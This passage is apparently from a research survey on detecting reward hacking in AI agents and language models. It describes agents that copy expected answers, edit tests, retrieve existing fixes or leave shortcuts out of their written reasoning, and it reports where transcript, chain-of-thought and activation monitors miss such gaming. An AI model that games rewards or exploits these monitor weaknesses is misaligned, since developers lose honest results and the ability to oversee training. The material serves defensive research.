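The penalty can fail even when errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can work if the errors are also independent of true quality, but they doubt that real errors are. They suggest that dependence between errors and true quality explains why earlier researchers saw true quality fall during training even though reward models seem to have light tails.

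### Unusual improvements and ordinary-looking gaming

Even an accurate distance shows only that behaviour has changed, not whether the change is bad. Suppose a trusted coding agent always uses a slow sorting method and a new agent always uses a faster, correct one. The squared Hellinger distance between their choices is 1, the maximum. Another agent keeps the slow method but copies expected answers from the tests in 10% of tasks, compared with 1% for the trusted agent. Its squared distance from the trusted agent is only about 0.02. Any threshold low enough to catch the cheating would also flag the improvement.

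A penalty on distance has the same problem. Suppose a frozen copy of the trusted policy gets a proxy reward of 10 at a distance of 0, a policy that improved without gaming gets 14 at a distance of 5, and a gaming policy gets 40 at a distance of 6. No penalty ranks the improved policy first, because the penalty per unit of distance would have to be below 0.8 to rank it above the frozen policy and above 26 to rank it above the gaming policy. Opryshko and colleagues found that there was often no penalty strength in their tasks, either, that ranked the policy trained on the true reward above both alternatives.

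Distance may still be useful for deciding which agents to examine. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes a small language model trained on a word-guessing game with 156 possible words. Every policy confirmed to be gaming the reward had moved far from the behaviour in earlier logs, but separating harmful changes from harmless ones required a second signal from the logs. The study trained each policy only once, so the evidence is tentative.

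A simple test for unfamiliarity can raise many false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) compares several robot monitors on five tasks. One that measured how far the robot's observations were from familiar ones wrongly flagged 76% of successful runs on average. The paper's own monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain. One version caught 91% of failures and wrongly flagged 35% of successes. When either sign alone could trigger an alarm, it caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes.

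The requirement for uncertainty makes sense for a confused robot, but it could make the monitor miss specification gaming, because an agent that has practised an exploit many times may carry it out with no uncertainty.

### When gamed runs define what is normal

Many robot monitors learn what is normal from successful runs alone, because collecting examples of failure can be dangerous or expensive. If developers use the proxy reward to identify successful runs, gamed runs can enter the reference set, and the monitor then learns to treat gaming as normal.

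*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, a robot monitor that looks for erratic changes in planned actions. Sentinel adds up these changes over each successful run and sets its alarm threshold so that only a small fraction of those runs, δ, exceed it. If future successful runs come from the same distribution, the false-alarm rate is at most δ. FIPER has a similar guarantee.

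If the reference set contains gamed runs, this guarantee also limits detection. Suppose δ is 5% and half of the supposed successes are gamed. The monitor flags at most 5% of all supposed successes, so it flags at most 10% of the gamed runs, even if it never flags a genuine success. If 16% are gamed, the limit is about 31%.

Even with a clean reference set, a test for erratic changes cannot detect a robot that steadily does the wrong thing. Agia and colleagues give the example of a robot that confidently puts an object in the wrong place. Sentinel uses a vision-language model for such cases.

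A monitor can also miss specification gaming if it flags only some kinds of difference from trusted behaviour. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) train a monitor on successful runs to estimate how much of a task remains. It raises an alarm when the robot falls behind the usual pace but not when it is ahead, so a robot that closed a box sooner by crushing its lids would appear to be doing well. The researchers report an AUROC of about 78% for detecting failures in both simulated and real tasks.

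Statistical methods can reduce the effect of a few bad examples in the reference data. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes detectors for reference data with some contaminated states. Such methods generally work best when the bad examples are rare and unlike the rest. They are less likely to help if an agent used the same exploit in many reference runs, because those runs resemble one another.

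A more direct remedy is to check the reference runs against the true objective before using them. Römer and colleagues needed only 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, few enough for people to check every run.

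## Reading the agent's actions and reasoning

A measure of distance can show that an agent has departed from trusted behaviour, but not what the agent did. Developers usually find that out from the transcript, which records the agent's commands, their results and often the reasoning it wrote before each step. Language models read transcripts much faster than people do, so developers use them as monitors to look for signs that an agent succeeded by gaming the task.

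### What a transcript adds to the score

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) formally describes agents that do research by typing commands. At the end of a run, a verifier calculates the reward from the final state of the environment, such as the files the agent left. Two runs that leave the same files get the same reward, however the agent produced them. The paper counts a run as reward hacking if the agent obtained reward by subverting the measurement, which depends on the steps it took. In the paper's benchmark, HackBench, monitors must name the commands the agent used to cheat, so a person can check the verdict quickly.

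Suppose an agent has to train an image classifier and save its predictions for a test set. In one run, it trains a classifier that scores 93%. In another, it copies the correct labels from a hidden file, changes a few of them and also scores 93%. Only the second transcript contains the command that opened the label file. The monitor also needs information that the labels were off limits, since the same command would be legitimate if the task were to check them for errors. That information comes from the task description and from familiarity with how people do such work. Moya and colleagues proved that a monitor must have this kind of outside information.

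A monitor with too little of this information can do very badly. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model received the task description, transcript and official result of each run and had to decide whether the agent had gamed the task. Its accuracy was 36.4%. By majority vote over three trials, it flagged 35% of the runs with gaming and 62.5% of the runs without it, so a flag was evidence that the agent had not gamed the task.

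The model had not seen the grader's code or any record of how the run obtained its reward. If an agent edits a test file and then passes, but the grader uses its own copy of the tests, the edit made no difference and the pass may be real. BenchShield's reference labels therefore draw on several records. The transcript shows what the agent attempted, the grader's code shows which attempts could affect the score, and the outcome record shows whether one did. The test used only a small sample of runs, and monitors in other studies did much better with transcripts alone.

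Monitors also misread the evidence they have. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) examined 34 transcripts by hand for each monitoring model. Most correct detections pointed to a specific piece of code, such as a hard-coded benchmark pattern. Many misses occurred because the user in the transcript accepted the work without noticing the cheating, and the monitor treated this as proof that nothing was wrong. Monitors were also too trusting when an agent was open about flaws in its code, and they often dismissed gaming as poor engineering. A more explicit prompt did not stop them from confusing gaming with poor engineering, but a better model might, since *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) found that a more capable monitor was better at separating reward hacking from honest failure.

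### Catch rates with and without reasoning

An agent's reasoning can be the most revealing part of a transcript, because the agent may write that it can't solve the problem and will return the expected values instead. *CoT Monitoring*, an early study of this kind of evidence by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), found that in coding tasks, monitors that read the reasoning caught far more gaming than monitors that read only the actions. The researchers also noticed that agents' exploits became more complex and harder to detect as training continued on a larger scale.

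*Terminal Wrench* (2026) measured how much worse a monitor detects gaming when it can't see the agent's reasoning. The researchers prepared three versions of each gamed run: the original, one with the explicit mentions of hacking in the reasoning rewritten, and one with only the commands and their outputs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave each version a suspicion score, which the researchers compared with its scores for 2,352 legitimate runs.

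The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.97 with the full reasoning to 0.92 with actions alone, but an AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that would raise far too many false alarms. At a threshold that flagged 5% of legitimate runs, the catch rate fell from 82% to 44%. Rewriting the reasoning mattered most for exploits that resembled ordinary work, such as replacing a required algorithm with a simpler one.

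Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used a stricter false-alarm rate of 2%. They trained versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution whose rules included never gaming an evaluation. They then trained the resulting models and the original in coding environments that rewarded gaming. All learned to game the impossible tasks from Zhong and colleagues' benchmark. Three Claude models scored each gamed run for signs of misbehaviour.

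On the contest problems, the monitors caught most of the gamed runs. The main exception was the smallest monitor, Haiku 4.5, which without access to the reasoning caught 86% of the original model's gamed runs but only 61% of the constitution-trained models'. On bug-fixing tasks from real software, all three monitors caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' gamed runs. When Khursheed and colleagues compared only the 70 tasks that every model had gamed, the catch rates were about the same across models. The constitution-trained models therefore seem to have cheated more often on tasks where cheating is hard to spot, with little sign that they hid it better.

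Seeing the agent's reasoning made no difference for the two larger monitors. It helped Haiku 4.5 on the contest problems but lowered its catch rate on the bug-fixing tasks. This differs from the result in *Terminal Wrench*, perhaps because code that passes an impossible test usually contains an obvious special case.

The thresholds are uncertain. For the contest problems, the researchers set them using 187 honest passes, so the 2% false-alarm rate is based on fewer than four runs. Even if the rate were exactly 2%, most alarms would be false if gaming were rare. If 8 of 1,000 accepted outputs were gamed, a monitor that caught 61% of the gamed ones would raise about 5 correct alarms and 20 false ones.

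### A judge with planted biases

These tests check whether an agent gamed a finished task. During training, developers also need to know when gaming begins, and the outputs may be essays or medical advice, with no commands to inspect. A language model often sets the reward for such outputs by scoring them against a rubric. This scoring model may have several hidden biases, so nobody can be sure which one the agent is exploiting or when it started doing so.

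Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting the bias themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, the proxy reward is

clean score + 0.5 × b.

The clean score comes from an ordinary judge. A second judge sets b to 1 if the output contains a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The researchers train the agent on the total but record the two parts separately. The clean score is only a stand-in for true quality, because the ordinary judge may have biases of its own.

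Wang, Hao and colleagues planted four biases, which favoured particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each bias on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. Six of the eight runs ended in gaming, with the proxy reward still rising after the clean reward had levelled off or begun to fall. The model did not exploit the tone bias when following instructions or the format bias when answering health questions. The researchers suggest that it produced these features too rarely to discover that they were rewarded.

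The researchers dated the start of gaming to the first step at which two measures were both high: the average gap between proxy and clean reward, and the share of top-scoring outputs that used the shortcut. Since the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.1 means that 20% of outputs receive it. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The results were usually similar, but for the format bias they ranged from step 301 to step 443 because the shortcut spread gradually.

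Gaming began much earlier in some runs than in others, and the odds ratio helps explain why. The ratio is the odds that a good answer contained the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer did, measured over the first 60 steps. For example, if a fifth of good answers and a third of poor ones praised themselves, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.5, and the ratio would be 0.5. The table also shows the dates that three detectors gave.

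| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio | Gaming began (step) | Fixed monitor | Fixed monitor with score | Detection agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 169 | 190 | 132 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 | 283 | 263 | 383 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 332 | 290 | 482 |
| Health, tone | 1.02 | 68 | Missed | Missed | 75 |
| Health, particular words | 0.91 | 91 | Missed | Missed | 86 |
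| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | Missed | Missed | 454 |

In both kinds of task, gaming started sooner when the feature was more closely associated with good answers, probably because training reinforced the feature along with the good answers that contained it. This makes monitoring harder, because the shortcuts that appear first are the ones that look most like good work.

Gaming also made the models less capable. On a separate test of instruction following, the starting model scored 31.7 and a model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, but the three models that gamed scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On the health benchmark, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Two of the models that gamed scored 43.2 and 44.4, so a developer who compared them only with the starting model would have seen a slight improvement.

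### Comparing early and late outputs

The fixed monitor in the table examined three outputs from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps. It read the prompt, reasoning and answer, and judged each step independently. It missed all three health runs. A second version was also given the proxy score, but it missed the same three runs and was less accurate overall at estimating when gaming began in the others. The score could not help much because it was high for both real and gamed successes.

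A single output can look innocent even when the pattern across outputs is obvious. In one of the health runs, the planted bias rewarded a closing phrase that invited the reader to "feel free" to ask more. One such ending is ordinary politeness, but the pattern is suspicious when nearly every high-scoring answer ends that way and earlier answers did not.

The detection agent, RHDA, is a language model that can inspect any training step, count words and run its own analyses. It sees the prompts, outputs, rubrics and proxy scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. In the successful runs that the researchers examined closely, it compared early and late outputs, guessed what the shortcut was and measured how common it was at steps in between. It then narrowed the search to the point where the shortcut began to spread. RHDA found gaming in all six runs, and its estimates of when the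 gaming began were off by 20 steps on average.

Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found all six with each of four models when given the same data. Its dates were less accurate, with average errors between 33 and 70 steps. One version dated self-praise in the health answers to step 158 instead of 460 because it mistook longer answers for the exploit. The freedom to compare checkpoints therefore seems to matter more for finding gaming than RHDA's special tools, which mainly help to date it.

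RHDA cost only about five cents per run, but it used more than 16 times as much text as the fixed monitors, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, reading more text probably doesn't fully explain the difference. In an early trial with a different model, the agent compared little more than the first and last outputs, and dated the gaming to step 631 when it had begun at step 116.

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested the detectors only on the six runs with gaming, so the rate of false alarms on runs without gaming is unknown. Ordinary training also changes how a model writes, which could cause false alarms. The planted shortcuts also left words or formats that a program could count, but a model that learned to make weak medical arguments sound convincing might leave no such trace.

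### A behaviour monitor for coding agents

Coding agents leave more evidence, because the transcript records every file they open and every command they run. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes a monitor that uses this record during training. The tasks come from real, public bug fixes on GitHub, and the agent earns its reward when its fix passes the tests, so it can succeed by finding the original fix online.

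The team first reviewed how often agents behaved suspiciously and how often the suspicious attempts passed. They had already closed some known loopholes, for example by removing later changes from each project's history. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Searching outside sources for the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
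| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changing how the tests run | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Only the first two behaviours had above-average pass rates, but a common behaviour can account for many passes even if its pass rate is low. Attempts that fitted code to the visible tests and passed made up about 15% of all attempts (30.0% × 51.6%), compared with about 3% for attempts that retrieved a solution and passed. A developer who looked only for behaviours with above-average pass rates would miss the larger group.

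The monitor checks each transcript against a list of suspicious patterns, such as a request for the original fix, and training penalises the attempts that match. From time to time, a reviewing agent reads new transcripts, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If it finds a new recurring shortcut, the team adds the pattern to the list. The table shows the results, averaged over three benchmarks. The first and last rows follow from the other two.

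| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without triggering the monitor ("clean" success) | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passes that triggered the monitor, as a share of all passes | 42% | 0.9% |

A developer who compared only pass rates would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, which had a pass rate nearly 8 points higher but a clean success rate 20 points lower. Clean success also fell sharply late in that model's training, while the pass rate could stay high.

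These figures probably overstate the improvement. A success counts as clean whenever the monitor flags nothing, and the same monitor shaped the training, so a success that relied on a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would still count as clean. Auditing a random sample of the clean successes would show roughly how many were real.

Some of the listed behaviours can also be innocent. In one of the team's examples, an agent that had been told not to modify the tests added a new file to the test folder to reproduce a bug. Programmers often do this when debugging, but the team treats it as a risk because the extra file could affect the evaluation.

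### When the reasoning leaves out the shortcut

A transcript can look innocent even when the agent is gaming the specification. The actions may resemble ordinary work, as when a program uses a rule of thumb that happens to pass the tests, or the written reasoning may not be how the agent reached its answer.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on mathematics problems in which what looked like the problem number was the answer. One problem asked how many ways seven books could be arranged on a shelf. The model wrote a plausible solution that ended by multiplying 2, 2, 6 and 4. The product is 96, but the model wrote 48, the correct answer. Its reasoning never mentioned the problem number, and a hurried reader might mistake the calculation for a valid one.

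Their method, TRACE, does not rely on what the reasoning says. It assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the problem, so a model that is gaming the task should be able to earn the reward before it has finished reasoning. The method has four steps:

1. Cut the model's written reasoning short at several points.
2. At each point, make the model answer immediately. In mathematics, the researchers collected five answers per cut.
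3. Calculate the average proxy reward of those answers.
4. Plot this reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.

Suppose an honest attempt and a gamed one both earn the full reward at the end.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, honest attempt | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Average reward, gamed attempt | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

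TRACE flags an attempt if its area is larger than the model's average before training. Reasoning length would not work as a substitute for the area, because it changed similarly whether or not a model gamed the task.

To identify gamed successes, the researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one. A model that had relied on the hint then failed. They compared detectors by F-1 score. In mathematics, TRACE scored more than 65% higher than a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the model's reasoning. In programming, it scored more than 30% higher than a 32-billion-parameter one. In one experiment, where a single model faced problems both with and without the loophole, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in mathematics and 0.6 in programming, while the monitor scored about 0.7 and below 0.1.

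TRACE can also help developers find loopholes they don't know about. Wang, Joshi and colleagues divided a model's attempts into two groups by the area TRACE measures and asked a language model how the groups differed. The language model identified the problem numbers as the loophole. It failed to identify them when the attempts were grouped by the reasoning monitor's verdicts instead.

The method uses the proxy reward, but it measures the rewards the model would have received for answering earlier, which the ordinary training record does not contain. The assumption about effort connects these rewards to gaming. However, an honest attempt also earns its reward early if the problem is easy enough for the model to solve quickly. The model can also earn an early reward on multiple-choice questions by guessing.

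The two methods are complementary because reading the reasoning works better when the exploit requires reasoning. In a further experiment, the researchers disguised the hint as a calculation, for example by writing 12 as 3 × 3 + 3. The model then had to write out the calculation, so the large monitor could recognise what it was doing.

TRACE also needs a starting model that does not already game the task, since gaming would raise the threshold. Its users need enough access to interrupt the model and score its early answers, which outside users of commercial systems often lack. It does not work if the model writes no reasoning, as happened with the smallest model in one programming experiment. The planted loopholes were simple, so TRACE's accuracy on more realistic ones is unknown.

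### Penalties based on a monitor's verdict

The Qwen Team's results suggest that developers can reduce gaming by penalising whatever a monitor flags. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this approach more strictly, using labels that did not depend on the monitor. They trained Qwen3-4B in three settings, where it could game the reward by replacing the tests in a coding task, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis or padding a biography with invented facts. The model wrote no reasoning, so the monitors could use only its outputs or its internal activity.

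In the coding task, a simple penalty gave little protection, and most runs still ended in gaming. A monitor's accuracy before training did not predict how well it would work, because training against a monitor can weaken it. Even at 70% accuracy, simulated monitors that made random mistakes did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. Egashira and colleagues likewise found that random errors in verifiers did less harm than errors that followed a rule.

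A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy worked because its penalties meant that gaming earned less than honest attempts. Wong and colleagues calculate that a gamed attempt earned 0.8 points on average after penalties, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt, even though most honest attempts failed.

Among real monitors, more capable language models worked better during training. Four of the monitors had similar accuracy before training but led to different final results. The trained model solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly when GLM 5.1 was the monitor, and 12.7% when Qwen3 235B was.

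Easier training problems also reduced gaming. Without any monitor, every run on the hardest set ended in gaming, compared with 60% on the easiest set, where the untrained model could already solve about half the problems. This is compatible with Deng and colleagues' finding that easy problems should not come first, because their result concerned the order of a fixed set of problems. In both cases, gaming spread more readily when honest successes were rare.

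Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems with a lower alarm threshold and a stronger judge. In the medical setting, this reduced gaming by 23 percentage points, to about the rate of a model trained without the loophole. That rate was above zero because the model sometimes agreed with wrong diagnoses even before training. In the biography setting, the improved judge reduced gaming by 86 points. A monitor that read the model's internal activity reduced it by only 9 points there, although *HACKTRACE* (2026) reports that a monitor of this type stayed accurate when used as a training penalty for coding agents.

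Across all their experiments, Wong and colleagues found no method that removed gaming completely without some loss of performance. The Qwen Team's monitor may have worked better because it read whole transcripts and the team kept updating it. But part of the difference could come from how the two groups measured success, since only Wong and colleagues could count the gaming their monitors missed.

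## Signals from inside the model

Monitors that read an agent's text can miss a shortcut that the text does not mention. Developers who can run the model can also look for evidence in its internal calculations. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations, which every layer changes. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per token after each one. Developers can also compute a gradient for any finished output, which shows how to change the model's parameters to make that output more likely.

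A model that works out a sorting method probably has different activations from one that copies the expected answers, even if their programs earn the same reward. A classifier might learn to tell the two apart. The classifier would still need information from outside the reward, because the limit Moya and colleagues proved also applies to monitors that read a model's internals.

### Classifiers on activations

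A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained such classifiers on two versions of the same model, one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking.

Single activations are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated calculations. The monitor therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features often match concepts that people can recognise. The classifiers use them to estimate, for each token, how likely the text is to come from the hacking version. The monitor averages these estimates over tokens and layers and raises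 an alarm if the result reaches 0.5.

Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on model versions it had not been trained on, whose own training data contained 5% to 90% reward hacking. Its F1 scores, measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across three model families. When the models reasoned before answering, the signal was strongest early in Llama and near the end in Qwen, so a monitor that covered only the first part of the reasoning would work better for Llama than for Qwen.

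The training labels show which version of the model wrote the text, but not whether a particular answer missed the goal, so a good answer from the hacking version is still labeled as hacking. The classifier could also have learned differences in style between the two sets of training examples.

*HACKTRACE* instead labels individual runs by what the agent did. It collects 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, where the model was told to make the visible tests pass by any means. In some runs the agent could edit the tests, and in others it could only change its solution. GPT-5.4 judged most of the runs from the final files and the results of the visible and hidden tests. A person, helped by a language model, checked 305 of the labels and agreed with 97% of them.

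The main classifier scores every token from the activations at two layers, then averages the eight highest scores. This helps when only a short stretch of code reveals the shortcut. If 8 of 600 tokens score 5 and the rest score 0, the average over all tokens is about 0.07, but the average of the top eight is 5.

On new problems, the activation classifier reached an AUROC of 0.987, and a much simpler detector using 22 features of the finished code and tests reached 0.985. The difference was larger at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest runs, where the classifier caught 92% of shortcuts and the simpler detector caught 75%. A combined monitor caught 99%.

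The activations are also available while the agent is still writing. The classifier's AUROC was already 0.917 halfway through the agent's final turn. The calculation takes about 3 milliseconds because it reuses activations the model has already computed.

### Where the labels come from

A classifier can be very accurate on its own labels and useless for finding gamed successes. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) labels reasoning as good if its reward is at least 2 and bad if it is 0.5 or less, on a scale from −1 to 3. The paper acknowledges that these labels are only a proxy. An answer that earned a reward of 3 through gaming would be labeled good, so a classifier trained on these labels would learn to classify answers like it as good.

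*HACKTRACE* tests this problem directly by training classifiers on the same kind of activations with different labels. The table shows how well each classifier recognised shortcuts when the agent could edit the tests. The first two each had 294 positive examples.

| Label used in training | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, only runs that passed the visible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent took a shortcut, whether or not it worked | 0.94 | 0.91 |
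| Shortcut passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Run passed the visible tests | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The classifier in the last row predicted passes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. But among passing runs, it was no better than chance at separating shortcuts from honest work. Both kinds of run had the same label, so the classifier had the same limitation as the reward record. A different classifier, which read the model's state after a question about its honesty, reached 0.71 with pass labels. Both figures come from only 17 problems, so they are uncertain.

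Training on labels that used the hidden tests gave much better results on passing runs. The results were weak on failed shortcuts, which the training data counted as negative examples. This may not matter for finding gamed successes, but a developer who wants to discourage cheating during training should label failed attempts as cheating too.

Missing labels caused a similar error. At first, GPT-5.4 judged only runs that had passed or changed the tests, and skipped those with very short solutions. Some agents had emptied the test file and written no solution, so their runs were skipped and entered the data as honest. One activation classifier trained on these labels usually scored such runs as less likely to be shortcuts than honest failures, with an AUROC of 0.16. Judging the skipped runs added 8,413 shortcuts to the dataset.

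The early labels may also have harmed training. When the researchers used the honesty-question classifier as a strong penalty, it deducted an average of 1.99 points from honest passes, which earned only 1 point. By step 360, 90% of attempts contained no solution. With the completed labels, the same type of classifier was used, and honest passes made up 26.2% of attempts late in training, compared with 6.1% with the early labels. The labels were not the only cause, because an activation classifier trained on the early ones penalised honest passes by only 0.05 points.

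### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, developed a method that needs far fewer labels. They expect a response that relies on a loophole to pull the model's parameters in a different direction from an honest one, even if both contain plausible reasoning. Their method, GRIFT, has five steps:

1. Find the five layers that change the activations most, and add a small set of adjustable parameters to each.
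2. For each response, compute the gradient of its log-probability with respect to those parameters, given the prompt.
3. Compress the gradient by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix, then scale the result to length 1. This is the response's fingerprint.
4. Divide the fingerprints into two groups of similar ones.
5. Inspect the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group to decide which group is gaming.

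A response's score depends on its squared distances from the two centres, d_H for the gaming group and d_G for the honest group:

score = exp(−d_H) / [exp(−d_H) + exp(−d_G)].

If d_H is 0.4 and d_G is 1.2, the score is about 0.69, so the response probably belongs to the gaming group.

The researchers tested GRIFT on mathematics and programming problems with planted hints, and on multiple-choice logic questions that a model could pass by guessing. To identify gamed answers, they used wrong hints on the hinted problems, as in the TRACE experiments, and had GPT-5 judge the reasoning on the logic questions. GRIFT's F1 score was about 80% on programming, compared with 60% for TRACE and 10% for a language model that read the reasoning. On logic, the three methods scored about 80%, 60% and 40%, respectively.

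They then used the fingerprints to clean training data. They stopped training before gaming took over, collected responses with correct final answers and removed those that GRIFT classed as gamed. The table shows accuracy after further training on the remaining responses, measured so that relying on the hint did not count as success.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 30.5% | 19.6% |
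| Trained on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Trained on responses selected by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Trained on responses selected by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Trained throughout without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% |

GRIFT recovered only part of the lost ability, but on programming it was the only filter that improved the model. On mathematics, 88% of the responses GRIFT kept were honest, compared with 71% for TRACE.

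The method depends on the two groups matching honest and gamed responses. Its F1 score fell once more than 90% of responses were gamed, because the grouping procedure tends to produce groups of similar size. It would probably score poorly for the same reason when gaming is rare, as it is in the best current models. The procedure also produces two groups even when there is no gaming, so inspecting the examples is essential. In the experiments, strong language models inspected them without being told what the loophole was. They could succeed only if some responses contained visible clues, such as a step that did not follow.

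### Outliers in a reward model

When a reward model scores the task, developers can read its activations instead of the agent's. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced a reward model that compresses each response into a short internal representation. Training pushes the model to keep information that helps predict which response people prefer and to discard the rest. The representations of gamed responses tended to lie far from those of ordinary ones.

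Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turned this observation into a statistical test. They record the representations of responses from the model before reinforcement learning, and calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. A new response with representation s has a squared Mahalanobis distance of

d² = (s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ).

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary responses vary little. Suppose a representation has two independent parts with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response that differs from the average by 2 in the first part has a distance of 2, while one that differs by 0.5 in the second has a distance of 5. If ordinary responses follow a normal distribution, the probabilities of distances at least this large are about 14% and 0.0004%. The test flags a response when this probability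 is below 1%, and the share of responses flagged measures how severe the gaming is.

In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, gamed responses were consistently outliers. The share of responses flagged as outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, so developers could use the rise to decide when to stop. Outliers did not reliably correspond to gaming in an ordinary reward model without the compression, so developers cannot simply add the test to an existing reward model.

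GPT-4 labelled responses as gamed if they showed familiar faults such as excessive caution, repetition or missing the question. The results therefore show that the test finds these faults, but a less familiar exploit might not be an outlier. The compression also keeps any bias that the human raters share, because the bias helps to predict their choices. Like other measures of distance, the test could also flag a real improvement.

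Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a classifier on the reward model's activations while a second model, the Hacker, tries to earn high rewards without being caught. The positive examples are responses that people preferred and that also passed a separate check for the task. The negative examples come from the Hacker, but some of its responses may be good, so the researchers select those with a high value of

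(1 − C) × G.

G measures how far the reward for the Hacker's response exceeds the reward for the preferred response, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected ones. C measures whether the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker responses earn 1, 2 and 4 points, G is 2. The score is then 0.2 if C is 0.9 and 1.6 if C is 0.2. A new and better kind of answer could also score highly, so these negative labels are less dependable than audits.

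Using the classifier to reduce suspicious rewards in training cut a Llama model's rate of gaming on coding tasks from 56.9% to 18.4%, and performance on held-out tests improved slightly. The gaming rate was still well above the 3.8% measured before reinforcement learning.

Other work tries to show why a response scored well. *IR³* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to divide a reconstructed reward into contributions from separate features. If a flattery feature contributed 2.6 points to a score of 3, a reviewer would know to check the response for flattery. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a related method, CausalRM, which separates features linked to human preference from misleading ones such as length.

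### New exploits, other models and later training

Evidence that internal readings carry over to new exploits is limited but encouraging. Beigi and colleagues studied three tasks, covering flattery, excessive length and coding, and report that a classifier trained on one helped suppress gaming on the others. Wilhelm and colleagues' test on unseen model versions is weaker, because all the versions learned from the same collection of reward-hacking examples.

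*HACKTRACE* also tried its classifiers on agents that had not been told to pass the tests by any means necessary. When these agents could edit the tests, they still took shortcuts in 19.5% of runs. At the threshold that had previously flagged 1% of honest runs, the main classifier flagged 3% of honest runs and caught 82% of shortcuts. When the tests were read-only, shortcuts were rare, and the classifier caught 27 of the 37 shortcuts.

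None of these studies transferred a classifier from one model family to another. Activations in different networks do not have the same meaning, so Wilhelm and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each family. *HACKTRACE* repeated its comparison of labels on a Llama model, using newly trained classifiers, and found the same pattern. This supports the advice about labels, but a developer with a new model would still have to collect runs from it to train a classifier.

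Training can also change a model enough to make an older classifier less accurate. With a strong penalty based on activations, the share of Qwen3-8B's passes that were gamed fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. In one set of runs, the main classifier's AUROC fell from 0.999 in the first 20 steps to 0.94 (confidence interval 0.79–1.00) in steps 61 to 120. Those later steps included only 36 gamed passes, so the decline may be due to chance.

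A penalty based on the words in the code failed much more clearly. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, as the agent stopped writing comments that revealed the shortcut. An activation classifier that was not used in that training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. This is reassuring because 93% of the gamed solutions in one part of the original data had mentioned the shortcut in a comment, so the classifier might have been recognising little more than those comments.

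### Shortcuts and missed goals

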